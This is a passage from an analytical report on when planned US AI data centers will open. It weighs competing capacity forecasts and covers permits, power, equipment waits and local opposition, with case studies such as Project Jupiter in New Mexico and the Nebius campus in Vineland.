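| Before SynMax's earliest date | 12 | 2.2 GW | 11 (92%) | 2.2 GW (99%) | 282 days |
| Between the earliest and median dates | 39 | 3.3 GW | 31 (79%) | 2.6 GW (79%) | 106 days |
| Before the median date | 100 | 7.5 GW | 66 (66%) | 5.2 GW (69%) | 192 days |

Only one project, a small one of 30 MW, beat SynMax's earliest date. The last row is harder to interpret because SynMax writes that accuracy at the median date "lands near 50%", as it should for the midpoint of a forecast, but its table shows 66% by number of projects and 69% by capacity.

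The rows must overlap, because their capacities add up to 13 GW and the list had only 11 GW. If the last row includes the other two, 49 of its projects are in neither. Twenty-four of those (49%) were late, which may be the "near 50%" that SynMax means. But only 0.4 GW of their 2.0 GW (20%) was late, so this explanation fits the number of projects but not their capacity.

The same reading implies that roughly 90% of the capacity in the remaining 68 projects opened on time, which SynMax doesn't mention. These projects total about 3.5 GW and had listed dates no earlier than SynMax's median. About 5.5 GW on the list was late, and 5.2 GW of that is already in the table, so only about 0.3 GW of the 3.5 GW can have been late. If that is right, a forecaster with satellite images could have identified in September 2025 both a group of projects almost certain to be late and a larger group very likely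 to be on time.

This is one test of one list, and SynMax, which sells the forecasts, chose what to publish. SynMax also forecasts when construction ends but checks the result against reported startup dates, which can be wrong. If a reported date is too late, a project looks delayed when it is not. SynMax confirmed with a thermal camera that the first data hall at the Helios campus in Texas was running by July 31, 2026, but IIR still listed its opening as November 30, and SynMax's own estimate was early October.

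### The second half of 2026

SemiAnalysis forecast that about 21 GW of data center capacity would open in 2026, and IIR's records give the same total, according to SynMax's *2026 Won't Deliver 21 GW of Data Centers. It Will Deliver 14–16* (2026). SynMax expects 14 to 16 GW to open in the US. If SynMax is right, a quarter to a third of the 21 GW will be late, and SemiAnalysis' forecast, which hardly changed in six months, was 5 to 7 GW too high throughout that period.

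Goldman Sachs came close to SynMax's range using different data. Its analysts counted 2.2 GW opened in the first quarter and expected another 11.5 GW by the end of the year, for a total of 13.7 GW. Their article calls almost the same amount, 13.6 GW, "scheduled", but they had probably already reduced that figure to allow for late projects. If 11.5 GW is 60% of what developers had scheduled for the last three quarters, the full-year schedule was about 21 GW, the same as IIR's.

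For 21 GW to open in 2026, developers would have had to open an average of more than 6 GW in each of the year's last three quarters, almost three times the first-quarter figure. They opened 8.5 GW in all of 2025. The lower forecasts therefore look more plausible, though some of the gap between forecasts could come from differences in how the firms define "open" and measure power.

The later evidence favors SemiAnalysis on whether the projects are real. In August, SynMax's *Placing the Bust* found that only 10% of the US capacity due in 2026 showed no activity on the ground. In February, Sightline had found no visible construction for 11 of the 16 GW it tracked. The comparison overstates the progress, because SynMax counts clearing land as activity and developers had six more months to begin. Some projects had probably also moved to 2027 and dropped off the 2026 list, but work had clearly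 begun on most of the capacity that remained.

SynMax's total has more support than its explanations for the shortfall. In July, the firm wrote that projects under construction were on schedule and that the delays came before builders broke ground. But by its own numbers, only about 2 GW of the 21 GW was on uncleared land, so the other 3 to 5 GW of the shortfall must come from sites where work had started but the opening date was too early. By September, the firm still expected less than 21 GW, but *You Asked for Our Recipe. Here It Is* blamed a shortage of advanced packaging, a late step in making AI chips. That shortage could leave finished buildings without computers, but it wouldn't stop construction.

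Other reports from the second half of the year show construction growing despite the delays. The real estate firm CBRE (2026) counted 7.5 GW under construction in eight main North American markets at midyear, 24.8% more than six months earlier. Power-related delays had slowed activity at the end of 2025. Microsoft lowered its spending forecast for 2026 by only about 3% because of the late deliveries it reported in October.

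The outlook for 2027 is worse. In mid-August, 39% of the US capacity due that year, or roughly 14 GW, was on land that nobody had cleared, according to SynMax. A year earlier, SynMax had found no development at more than 70% of the projects due in 2027. The two figures use different units, but developers evidently started a good deal of work in between. SynMax argues that projects that haven't broken ground by late 2026 can't realistically open in 2027. If so, about two-fifths of that year's capacity will be late even if every site already under way opens on time. That makes Goldman Sachs' 50% for capacity due within two years look reasonable.

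### Projects that never open

Few cancellations are on record. Sightline had counted nine by February, about 1% of the projects on its list. Four months later the firm, by then renamed, concluded that roughly half of announced US capacity "will never get built" (Zou and Taylor). The firm gave no deadline or method, and it was launching a product that scores each project's credibility.

The two figures can both be right, because few developers announce that they have abandoned a project. Counting only announced cancellations misses projects like Data City, so it greatly understates the failure rate. Counting every project without recent news as a failure would overstate the rate, and could have included Abilene in its early years.

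Connection requests fail far more often than projects on a curated list. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects utilities and grid operators to commit to 28% of the 1,066 GW that US data center projects are now requesting, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Most Data Center Power Requests May Never Materialize* (2026). The forecast covers commitments to supply power, so the share that becomes working data centers should be smaller. BloombergNEF expects the US to have 194 GW of data centers in 2035. About 45 GW was already running at the end of 2025, judging by Goldman Sachs' figures. The remaining 149 GW is 14% of what developers have requested.

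Power plants have the longest record of grid connection requests, and fewer than a quarter of the proposed plants reached commercial operation, as Xie and colleagues note. The queues for power plants and data centers both contain duplicate filings, and in both, applying costs little compared with building. Many developers in both queues drop out when they learn how long the connection will take or what it will cost.

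The comparison has three flaws. The power plant rate covers requests that have had many years to succeed or fail, while most data center requests are very recent. A data center can also leave the queue and still open if it generates its own power. Finally, a power plant can sell to a whole region through the grid, while a data center usually needs a particular tenant that can afford to fill it with chips.

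The rate for power plants is therefore a reasonable first guess for a raw queue like ERCOT's, though it probably overstates how much will be built, given how much the requested capacity would cost. It doesn't fit a campus with a tenant and half-finished buildings, because late projects of that kind, such as Core Scientific's at Denton, usually still open.

The industry can grow even as projects are cancelled. Between December 2025 and July 2026, developers added 101 GW to the US pipeline, and BloombergNEF raised its forecast of US capacity in 2030 by 52%, to 118 GW. If developers keep announcing projects at that pace, the share that never opens could rise even as more data centers open each year.

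## Will a project start? Power, permits, equipment and local consent

An average completion rate is a poor guide to any single campus, because the same list can include Data City, which has little more than a website, and a site where a hyperscaler is about to start building. For a project that has not broken ground, five checks separate most of the serious plans from the rest: control of the land, a defined source of power, permits, a signed tenant, and orders for equipment with long delivery times. The checks later in this list are better evidence because they usually cost a developer more to pass.

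### Five checks before groundbreaking

If a developer has bought the land, the county recorder's office will have the deed. Leases and purchase options are harder to find, because the parties may record only a short memorandum, or nothing. The buyer is often a shell company, and connecting it to a developer can require a search of the state's business registry. A developer who is bluffing tends to name a county and an acreage but no parcel. A purchase is weak evidence that a project will start, because large operators routinely hold more sites than they use.

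The best evidence that a project will have power is a signed agreement with the utility. Some state utility commissions publish these agreements, often with the prices blacked out. A substation at the site is also good evidence. Lancium had one at Abilene two years before Crusoe announced a building there. Developers who bluff usually present a request for power as though the utility had granted it. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe developers who announce projects based on preliminary power estimates, before anyone has studied the connection. If the developer plans to generate its own power, the evidence to look for is an air permit, an order for generators and a way to get gas to the site.

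County planning boards publish agendas and minutes that show zoning decisions, and state environmental agencies publish applications for air permits. Searching these records by location is safer than searching by company. For Project Jupiter, a campus in New Mexico that Oracle will rent, the state's legal notice for the power plant lists Yucca Growth Infrastructure, LLC, of Austin, Texas, as the applicant. Another company, Acoma, had filed the earlier applications, and a third, Green Chile Ventures, signed the gas transport contract. A search for "Oracle" could easily miss all three. The notice also gives the plant's latitude and longitude, which anyone can compare with a satellite image.

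A common way to exaggerate a project's permitting progress is to describe one approval as if it were all of them. Rezoning allows a type of building on the land but doesn't approve the generators, and a project that needs both approvals can be delayed for a long time with only one.

A tenant's own statement is better evidence than its landlord's. Oracle called itself the "proud tenant" of Project Jupiter in its *New Mexico Environment Department Letter* (2026). Publicly traded developers disclose large leases in securities filings and on earnings calls, which is how outsiders could follow Core Scientific's promises to CoreWeave. Claims of strong interest from hyperscalers are weaker evidence, as is a letter of intent, which is usually not binding. A developer that doesn't name its tenant may still have one, because large technology companies often insist on secrecy.

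A long search for a tenant is a worse sign now than it would be in a slump. Only 1.4% of the space in the main North American markets was vacant in the first half of 2026, according to an article on the real estate firm CBRE's midyear report (Vincent, 2026). With so little free space, a site that really has power should find a customer fairly quickly.

Equipment orders are the hardest to verify, because most are private. Some suppliers announce large orders, and listed companies report their total purchase commitments. Air permit applications can also help, because the applicant has to describe the machines. Acoma's application for one of the two original power plants at Project Jupiter listed 34 gas turbines of two makes, "depending on availability for purchase". This wording suggests that Acoma had not yet ordered the turbines.

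According to SemiAnalysis, a project generally begins to leave the high-risk stage when it has secured at least two of land, power and permits, and preferably all three. For land, the firm accepts a completed purchase, a signed purchase agreement, a long ground lease, an exclusivity agreement or control through an affiliate. For power, it accepts a grid connection or the procurement of on-site generation. Permits include construction approvals and, where needed, air permits for generators. Knuhtsen and colleagues add that equipment orders are also crucial because they require deposits.

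The rule sorts projects into two groups without attaching a probability to either, and the result depends on how generously a reader applies it. An exclusivity agreement only stops a landowner from negotiating with others for a while, so under a generous reading, a developer could pass with one of these and a rezoning while spending very little. The full version, with all three items and a deposit on equipment, is much harder to fake.

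### How long power and equipment take

Even a developer who seems well placed can be unable to open on time, because the waits for power and equipment are often longer than construction. The table shows typical waits in 2026. *The U.S. Interconnection Queue System* (Heidari, 2026) is the source for the last row and uses data from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The other rows are from Knuhtsen and colleagues, whose firm sells data on equipment bottlenecks to investors.

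| Item | Wait |
| --- | --- |
| Grid connection in several metropolitan areas | 7–10 years |
| Most critical equipment, including transformers and switchgear | Over 1 year |
| Main product lines of GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric | 3–4 years |
| Bushings for transformer tap changers | 3–5 years |
| Gas turbines | Several years |
| Expansion of an equipment factory | 2–3 years |
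| New power plant, from connection request to operation | 5.2 years (median) |

A bushing is an insulated fitting that carries current through a transformer's casing. It is small, but the manufacturer can't deliver the transformer without it. Switchgear is the set of switches and breakers that controls and protects the electrical system.

Readers can use these waits to check an announced opening date. Crusoe took sixteen months at Abilene from clearing the land to running the first building. A developer that builds at that speed, but orders a transformer with a three-year wait only when it clears the land, could finish the building well over a year before the transformer arrives. Experienced companies therefore order transformers and switchgear while they are still planning the site. A developer that announces in late 2026 that it will open in 2027, and has ordered nothing, would need to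 find equipment that someone else had already reserved.

The equipment shortage will ease slowly. Hitachi Energy announced a new factory in South Boston, Virginia, in September 2025 but does not expect it to start operating until 2028. Meanwhile, buyers pay deposits to hold a place in manufacturers' queues, which shuts out developers with little capital. Deposits for on-site power systems are typically 10% to 15% of the price. Some companies buy from Chinese manufacturers instead. Knuhtsen and colleagues think xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, probably uses transformers or breakers from Sieyuan, one of those manufacturers. Other companies use prefabricated modules, which need fewer skilled workers on site.

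Long queues also limit the damage from a cancellation. If a developer gives up its place in the queue for a transformer, the manufacturer offers that place to the next buyer and the transformer goes to a different data center, so the country may end up with the same capacity.

Grid connections have no such quick substitutes. The local lines and substations may be too small for a new campus, and the region may also have too few power plants. Utilities can't count on proposed plants to supply the electricity, because most are never built. Of the generating and storage capacity that developers applied to connect between 2000 and 2020, only 13% was running by the end of 2025, about 76% had been withdrawn and 10% was still waiting, according to Heidari. The median wait for plants that did open has risen from less than two years in the early 2000s to more than five.

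Part of the problem is that developers share the cost of grid upgrades. If one developer withdraws a plant, the others may have to pay its share, and some then withdraw too. The average connection cost was $373 per kilowatt for plants that were withdrawn and $73 for those completed, a difference of $300 million for a one-gigawatt plant. Heidari found that withdrawals came in bursts in all seven regional grids. The evidence that one withdrawal causes another is weaker, because the tendency to withdraw together was significant in only four regions and was less than two percentage points.

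Gas plant developers have responded to demand from data centers, and gas capacity in the queue grew 86% in a year, to 253 GW. Historically, 17% of gas capacity in the queue has been completed, slightly more than the average for all projects. At that rate, the present queue would produce about 43 GW, while BloombergNEF's forecast implies more than 70 GW of additional data centers between the end of 2025 and 2030. The completion rate may be higher now because so many buyers want the power, but the turbine shortage tends to lower it.

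The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that analyzes energy markets, also expects grids to hold projects back. In its World Energy Outlook of November 2026, the agency says that planned data centers in Texas and Northern Virginia far exceed what the local grids can now support, and it expects that companies will not build them all. It reached the same conclusion about Denmark and Finland, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Grids can expand, so their current capacity does not limit what will open in the 2030s. But the current shortfall is a reason to use a lower completion rate for a Northern Virginia project without a signed connection than for one in a region with spare capacity.

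Federal rules are changing as well. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered the six regional grid operators under its authority to defend their rules for large users or propose new ones. Five asked for more time. In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards, had issued its highest level of alert about large computing loads, the third such alert in its 58 years. More than a gigawatt of data centers had dropped off the grid within seconds in incidents in 2024 and 2025. Developers who sign agreements now can't be sure whether new rules will speed up connections by removing speculative requests or slow them down by adding technical requirements.

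Companies with enough money have found ways around the queue. Meta is paying for the construction and operation of a power plant that the utility Entergy will dedicate to it. Oracle agreed with the Michigan utility DTE to supply batteries for its own load. Many others now plan to generate power on site, usually from gas. That replaces one long wait with several shorter ones, for generators, an air permit and often a pipeline, and failing to get any one of these can stop the project.

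### Project Jupiter

Project Jupiter, in Santa Teresa, New Mexico, may open years late even though it has a wealthy tenant and buildings already standing. STACK Infrastructure is developing the campus for Oracle, which will supply computing to OpenAI as part of Stargate. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects 1,750 MW of IT power, more than twice as much as the eight Stargate buildings at Abilene. News From The States reports that Doña Ana County backed $165 billion in bonds for the project. Epoch AI expects the campus to cost $66.3 billion, including chips.

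The original plan relied on two gas-fired power plants on the site, called East and West. Under federal air pollution rules, a plant of this kind that can emit 250 tons a year of a pollutant counts as a major source and must go through a more demanding review. In November 2025, Acoma applied for a separate permit for each plant. It asked for nitrogen oxide limits of 248.90 tons a year for East and 249.97 tons for West, which left West about 60 pounds below the threshold. Together, the plants could have emitted almost 499 tons a year, so the plan also depended on the state treating them as two sources.

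State reviewers calculated that East could emit up to 521 tons and West up to 388. They considered the requested limits too close to the threshold to enforce. By March the state had received about 7,155 public comments. It postponed its decision from April 22 to July 21 and ordered a hearing.

The developers withdrew both applications on April 27 and applied to use fuel cells from Bloom Energy instead. A fuel cell makes electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it. The developers promised that the change would "dramatically reduce water use and protect local air quality" (Bowling 2026, *NM Project Jupiter data center developers announce new plans for generating power*). Expected emissions of nitrogen oxides fell to about 37 tons a year, less than a tenth of the amount they had first requested.

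The fuel cells still release carbon dioxide. The campus is projected to emit 10.1 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, twice as much as Albuquerque, according to D’Ammassa (2026), in *Project Jupiter air permit hearing set for October in Sunland Park*. Searchlight New Mexico's *Environment Department emails raise questions about Project Jupiter emissions* (2026) reports that state staff noticed some estimates of pollutant concentrations had doubled in newer modeling of the fuel cell plant.

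The campus still needs gas after the switch, and it depends on a single 17-mile pipeline from the El Paso area. Transwestern, a subsidiary of Energy Transfer, agreed in September 2025 to have the pipeline in service by August 15, 2026. It asked FERC for permission in January under an expedited procedure. In March the New Mexico State Land Office refused to let the pipeline cross state land. FERC staff then objected that the state's historic preservation office had not approved the route, and Transwestern did not get that approval within the 30 days allowed. On May 15 FERC began a full review and asked for an analysis of routes that avoid state land. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, Transwestern replied under oath that no viable alternative existed.

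The land commissioner refused a second request in the summer, citing water use and emissions, as The Next Web's *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (2026) reports. In August, Transwestern moved its target date for the pipeline to February 1, 2027. Oracle responded that the campus "remains on schedule", according to KANW's *Proposed gas pipeline for Project Jupiter data center delayed to 2027* (2026).

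In October the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, challenged FERC's environmental assessment because it covered the pipeline but not the data center (Bowling (2026), in *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission’s review*). If FERC accepted the argument, it would probably have to prepare a longer environmental impact statement.

The air permit has also been delayed. In a statement to News From The States, Oracle blamed opponents for "deliberately foot-dragging". The state scheduled a hearing for October 19 and had until November 23 to decide. But Bowling (2026), in *New Mexico’s top court denies Project Jupiter request*, reported that the state Supreme Court paused the case in August and on September 1 refused to let part of it resume. KRWG's *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit* (2026) reported that the court ended the pause later that month. The hearing was moved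 to December 7.

In early November the developer, which had been pressing for a quick decision, waived the November 23 air permit deadline, according to Willis (2026) in *Project Jupiter developer waives air permit deadline*. It also joined the state in asking to postpone the December hearing. Gentin (2026) notes in *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* that the developers had never asked for a delay before and that the finished buildings still had no power.

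| Step | Earlier date | Latest date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision on the air permit | April 22, 2026, for the turbines | None, after the developer waived the November 23 deadline for the fuel cells |
| Gas pipeline in service | August 15, 2026 | February 1, 2027 (Transwestern's target in August) |
| First operation | Fourth quarter of 2026 | First half of 2027 (Oracle), 2029 (SemiAnalysis) |
| Whole campus complete | End of 2027, from a stormwater permit | End of 2028 (Epoch AI) |

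The last two rows describe different events. Oracle's June 10 guidance is for delivery to its customer, and SemiAnalysis's forecast from the same month is for first power. Epoch AI estimated the end of construction by adding a year to the stormwater date, a cautious guess based on satellite images. Epoch AI's and SemiAnalysis's estimates could both be right if the builders finish in 2028 and then wait for gas.

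The campus can't run on its planned power supply until it has everything it needs, so its opening date depends on the slowest item:

first power = the latest of (buildings ready, fuel cells permitted and installed, gas available).

A project with several unresolved steps is riskier than any single step. Suppose that the permit, the pipeline and the fuel cells each have a 70% chance of being ready by June 2027. If they are independent, the chance that all three are ready is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. In practice the chance would be somewhat higher, because the permit and the pipeline involve some of the same officials and opponents and so are not independent. The 70% figure is illustrative, and it looks generous for a permit with no decision date.

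The news since June makes Oracle's target of the first half of 2027 look unlikely, but it is weaker evidence for 2029. Transwestern's target is almost two years earlier than that, though companies tend to be optimistic about their own pipelines, and this one still lacked a route across state land in the summer. A forecaster could reasonably expect the first power between late 2027 and 2029, and should count none from the site in 2026.

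Project Jupiter also shows a limit of the two-of-three rule. The developers controlled the land and had chosen a source of power, so on a generous reading the project passes. It did start, but crews were clearing land in October 2025, before Acoma had applied for its air permits, so groundbreaking doesn't prove that a project has secured its power. The same kind of plan can also be much riskier in one state than in another. Abilene used on-site gas too, but Texas approved Crusoe's plant in six days, according to Cleanview, and the site already had a substation.

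### Local opposition

People who live near proposed sites object to noise, air pollution, water use and the strain on the local grid, and many doubt the economic promises. Electricity bills also anger them. In the PJM region, the annual cost of reserving enough generating capacity, which customers pay, rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in one year, according to Heidari. Growing demand was only one cause, along with plant retirements and a change in how PJM counts capacity.

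Community opposition stopped 16 US data centers in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier, according to Relae figures reported by McLaren. Local governments formally denied seven of the 16 and blocked four with zoning bans. Developers withdrew the other five. Relae estimated the planned investment at $64 billion.

TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* reports that local activism blocked or delayed $130 billion of projects in the first quarter of 2026, compared with $156 billion in all of 2025. The first-quarter figure is much higher than Relae's because it includes delays, not because opposition fell by half between the first quarter and the third. It could include the full value of Project Jupiter, which is still under construction. Some developers have begun to sue local governments over refusals, so a few of the blocked projects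 may return.

Very roughly, Relae's $64 billion of stopped projects would pay for 1.5 GW of server power at Epoch AI's typical costs if the estimates include chips, or 4.6 GW if they don't. With cooling and other losses, that is about 2 to 6 GW for whole sites. BloombergNEF found that developers added 101 GW to the US pipeline over seven months, or about 43 GW a quarter. The stopped projects would then equal somewhere between 4% and 14% of the new ones, far too little to shrink the pipeline.

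Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that even this overstates the effect, because opponents often defeat rezonings for projects that are still only planned but rarely stop a well-funded project already under way. They say nearly all the rejected rezonings in Georgia, the developer Compass's withdrawal in Prince William County, Virginia, and the withdrawn proposals in more than 20 states involved early plans.

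They make a similar case about moratoria, which freeze new construction permits while a government studies the effects of data centers. By April 2026, legislators in at least 12 states had introduced moratorium bills, and at least four counties in Indiana had enacted their own moratoria. None of the four counties had a data center. Maine, where developers had planned less than 5 MW of capacity, came close to enacting the first statewide moratorium, but the governor vetoed the bill.

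Construction figures give this argument some support. Vincent reports that Atlanta overtook Northern Virginia in data center construction in the first half of 2026. Yet Georgia is one of the states where counties have rejected projects and large electricity users have canceled. Many projects can evidently be defeated locally while many others are built nearby. The defeats may partly reflect the amount of building, since residents have more to oppose where developers are most active.

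But the argument is mainly about capacity due in 2026, and a site that loses a rezoning vote in 2026 might not have opened until 2029. Zoning bans also prevent projects that nobody has proposed yet, and a count of cancellations leaves these out. CBRE now lists local approvals, along with power and fiber connections, among the constraints on developers, and it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

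Knuhtsen and colleagues claim that blocked projects often move elsewhere, which is plausible but hard to measure. Someone could test this by checking whether the developers of Relae's 16 projects filed new applications in nearby counties over the following year. The five withdrawn projects are the most likely to reappear, because their developers avoided a formal rejection that opponents elsewhere could cite. Until someone does this check, $64 billion is best read as an upper limit on the investment lost from the projects Relae counted.

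Voters decided ballot measures about data centers in the November 2026 midterms, and McLaren describes these measures as a dominant theme. The influence of data centers on other races is less clear. The website Planetizen, which published McLaren's article, summarized Daily Yonder reporting as showing a mixed effect in rural counties. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concluded that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

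Some leading House Democrats have since called for a national moratorium on new data centers, including Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the House Rules Committee. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but President Trump could veto a bill, so a national freeze in the next two years looks unlikely. If one did pass, it would do more damage than local bans, because a developer who lost a vote in one county could no longer move the project to another. A freeze on new permits would probably spare buildings already under construction.

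## When will a project under construction finish?

Once construction starts, outsiders can use satellite images to estimate a project's opening date far more accurately than they could from its announcement. At four US sites, the first building took 16 to 33 months to go from land clearing to operation. The start of operation is the hardest point to identify, because a data center can look finished for months before its computers run.

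### What each sign proves

*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a guide from the Federation of American Scientists, lists the visible stages of construction in order: clearing, foundations, steel frame, roof, cladding, and then cooling and electrical equipment. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite, at ten meters per pixel, are good enough to date the clearing and the roof. Counting chillers requires commercial images, which cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each.

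| Sign | What it proves | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Land clearing | The developer is spending money on the site | Whether construction will follow soon |
| First structures | Contractors are putting up a building | Equipment deliveries and power |
| Finished roof | Indoor work can go ahead in bad weather | Months of electrical, cooling and computer installation |
| Chillers and generators in place | The main outdoor equipment has arrived | Whether the site has power and chips |
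| Heat from the chillers | Computers are running | How many, and for whom |

SynMax considers a project very unlikely to be canceled once its land has been cleared. Its *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026) reports one cancellation, a solar farm, among 136 GW of energy and data center projects with cleared land. SynMax also writes in *The Megawatt Is the Bottleneck* that it has never seen a data center canceled after clearing.

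But a stalled project doesn't count as canceled. The developer Fermi began clearing land for its Matador campus in October 2025, and Crusoe broke ground at its Goodnight campus about a month later. Crusoe had its first structures up by February 18, 2026, while Fermi had none six months after it started, according to SynMax. Fermi said it had finished its first phase "so fast that we paused construction temporarily", Cleanview's *The World's Largest Planned Data Center Is Running Into Trouble* reports.

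The first structures rule out this kind of stall, but SynMax says their appearance reduces the standard deviation of its predicted completion dates by only 15%. An uncertainty of six months either way would shrink to about five.

Once the roof is complete, most of the remaining work is indoors. Epoch AI assumes that a building starts running 150 days after its roof is complete, or later if images show that cooling or power equipment is missing. The first building at Abilene took about nine months to go from shell to full operation, so 150 days is somewhat short for a building of that size.

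### Nebius in New Jersey

Installed chillers can be a misleading sign of when a data center starts running. For example, Knuhtsen and colleagues, Epoch AI and SynMax all monitored the first building of the campus that DataOne is building for Nebius in Vineland, New Jersey, but they disagree about when it began to run.

| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| March 2025 | DataOne promises 25 MW by July, 50 MW by September and 100 MW by the end of the year |
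| June 2025 | The first delivery moves to August |
| September 2025 | An executive says that delivery is imminent, while crews are installing chillers for only 25 MW |
| Mid-December 2025 | Crews are still installing chillers for the second 25 MW |
| January 22, 2026 | Construction of the second building starts, according to SynMax |
| March 9, 2026 | A drone with a thermal camera finds the first building's chillers in place but cold |
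| April 15, 2026 | A satellite image shows about 30 chillers, enough for the first 50 MW |
| July 12, 2026 | More chillers are on the ground, apparently not connected |

The promise of 100 MW by the end of 2025 depended on two 50 MW buildings. According to SynMax, work on the second building began three weeks after the deadline, so images alone were enough to show that the promise could not be kept.

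The first building is harder to judge. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that about 25 MW was running from October and the full 50 MW from January or February 2026. Epoch AI's *Microsoft-Nebius New Jersey* also lists 50 MW as operating from early 2026. Both estimates rely on chillers as a sign of operation. But when SynMax flew its drone over the site in March, the whole roof was cold. A running data center of that size should give off plenty of visible heat.

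If SynMax is right, DataOne had only installed the cooling for 25 MW, and the usual account that 25 MW was "energized" in mid-December is wrong. Alternatively, the computers could have been idle or barely loaded on the day of the flight. The finding comes from a single flight by a firm that sells such flights, but it is more direct evidence of whether the site was operating than a count of chillers.

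Power has since become a problem at Vineland. DataOne secured 400 MW of engines from a Norwegian ship-engine maker, but by mid-2026 it had repeatedly failed to get an air permit for them, Cleanview reports. The German market report *Bauverzug* (2026) said in November that missing power connections had pushed some of Nebius' planned capacity into 2027, though it did not limit this to Vineland. Demand is not the obstacle, as Nebius' revenue grew 571% in the quarter it reported that month, according to Tech.eu's *Nebius sees profits leap, hit by data centre delays* (2026).

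### Core Scientific in Denton

Core Scientific ran late at Denton, Texas, for more ordinary reasons. It was converting a Bitcoin mining site into a data center for CoreWeave, and in late 2024 it told investors that it would begin delivering capacity by the middle of 2025. It narrowly met that target, with the first 8 MW at Denton running at the end of May, according to Epoch AI. But it missed its much larger target of 250 MW across its CoreWeave sites by the end of 2025.

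Core Scientific first ran into permit problems after it decided to add 70 MW at Denton. It then had to redesign the infrastructure for a new generation of Nvidia systems. In the summer, rain and wind kept contractors from pouring concrete and delayed the work by about 60 days, according to The Energy Mag's *Weather Disruptions Delay CoreWeave, Core Scientific AI Data Center in Texas* (2025), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Knuhtsen and colleagues suspect that an exploded transformer added to the delay.

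Weather got much of the blame, but the 60 days attributed to it make up only about a third of the roughly six-month delay. Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that an experienced operator would have allowed for problems like these in its schedule. A forecaster can also add time for a developer building its first large AI campus, even when no problem is visible yet.

CoreWeave told investors in November 2025 that a developer was "behind schedule". Fortune (2025) reported that CoreWeave lowered its revenue forecast for the year by about 3% and its capital spending forecast from $20–23 billion to $12–14 billion. The affected customer accepted later dates, so CoreWeave kept the full value of the contract.

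Once the halls were ready, the chips went in quickly. Denton had only a few racks in November and more than 16,000 GPUs by the end of December, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Deploys 16,000 GPUs at Delayed Texas Data Center for OpenAI* (2026).

A data center can be energized before a customer is paying for the capacity. In early 2026, Core Scientific had energized 350 MW across all its sites but was billing for only about 200 MW, according to Rallies' *Core Scientific Energizes 350 MW Capacity, Sees 200 MW Billing*. Anyone who checks a forecast against company reports needs to know whether the company is reporting energized or billed capacity.

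### Microsoft in Wisconsin

Microsoft's first Fairwater building in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, opened early. Microsoft (2026) announced in June that the building was fully operational and that construction had finished "ahead of schedule", but didn't give the schedule. According to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*, the plan in March 2025 was to complete the southern buildings and prepare them for operation by late 2026. The first one started running on April 16, 2026, at least five months before that.

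The building also shows that a data center can take more than six months to start operating after its equipment looks complete, even when nothing has gone wrong. Its cooling equipment and backup generators all looked complete in an image from September 26, 2025. It began operating 202 days later, and Microsoft called it fully operational only after another two months.

Only one building has the early finish. Epoch AI expects the second to be finished in February 2027, so if the March 2025 plan covered both, Microsoft will miss it for the second. Microsoft gives 2028 as the date for the facility next to the first building. If that is the same building, Epoch AI's estimate is at least ten months too early, even though its analysts saw an almost complete shell in May 2026.

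### How long construction takes

Published build times range from one year to more than four, mostly because they start and stop the clock at different points.

| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sightline Climate | Start of construction (implied) | Opening (implied) | 12–18 months |
| SynMax, promised dates | Land clearing | Date the company promised | About 18 months |
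| SynMax, own forecast | Land clearing | Construction complete | 21 months |
| FAS | Concept | Commissioning | 18–30 months |
| Epoch AI | Land clearing or first construction | 1 GW of facility power | Just over 1 year to 3.6 years |
| Knuhtsen and colleagues | Land purchase | Delivery | Can exceed 4 years |

Axios reported Sightline's figure without defining when the period starts or ends. Sightline applied it to projects with no visible construction, so it presumably runs from the start of construction to opening. Latitude Media, also reporting Sightline's findings, gave a similar figure of more than a year from permits to energization.

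The 18-month estimate from land clearing to completion that is often attributed to SynMax seems to come from its *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem*. Half of the projects that companies originally promised for the last quarter of 2025 had cleared their land by June 2024, up to 18 months earlier. That interval ends at the promised completion date, which many projects miss. SynMax's own forecasts are longer. Its *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did* gives a median completion date for a building called CLT04 that is 639 days, or 21 months, after the developer began preparing the site on March 13, 2026.

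Epoch AI's range is the only one for a whole gigawatt of capacity, which can take many buildings. The range is just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt. Its end dates were still forecasts when Epoch AI published it in November 2025. Amazon's New Carlisle campus was the first to pass 1 GW, in March 2026, according to Cleanview.

Abilene fits several of these figures. BD+C's *What hyperscale data centers teach the construction industry* reports 11 months to the first handover of data halls. The first building was running 12 months after vertical construction began. If Epoch AI's November 2026 date for the last two buildings is right, the campus will pass 1 GW of facility power about 30 months after clearing began.

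The first buildings at other sites took longer:

| Site | Land clearing | First building running | Time | IT power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abilene, Texas | May 2024 | September 2025 | 16 months | 103 MW |
| Vineland, New Jersey | May 2024 | Early 2026 (disputed) | At least 20 months | 50 MW |
| Vantage TX1, Texas | December 2023 | February 2026 | 26 months | 32 MW |
| Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin | July 2023 | April 2026 | 33 months | 369 MW |

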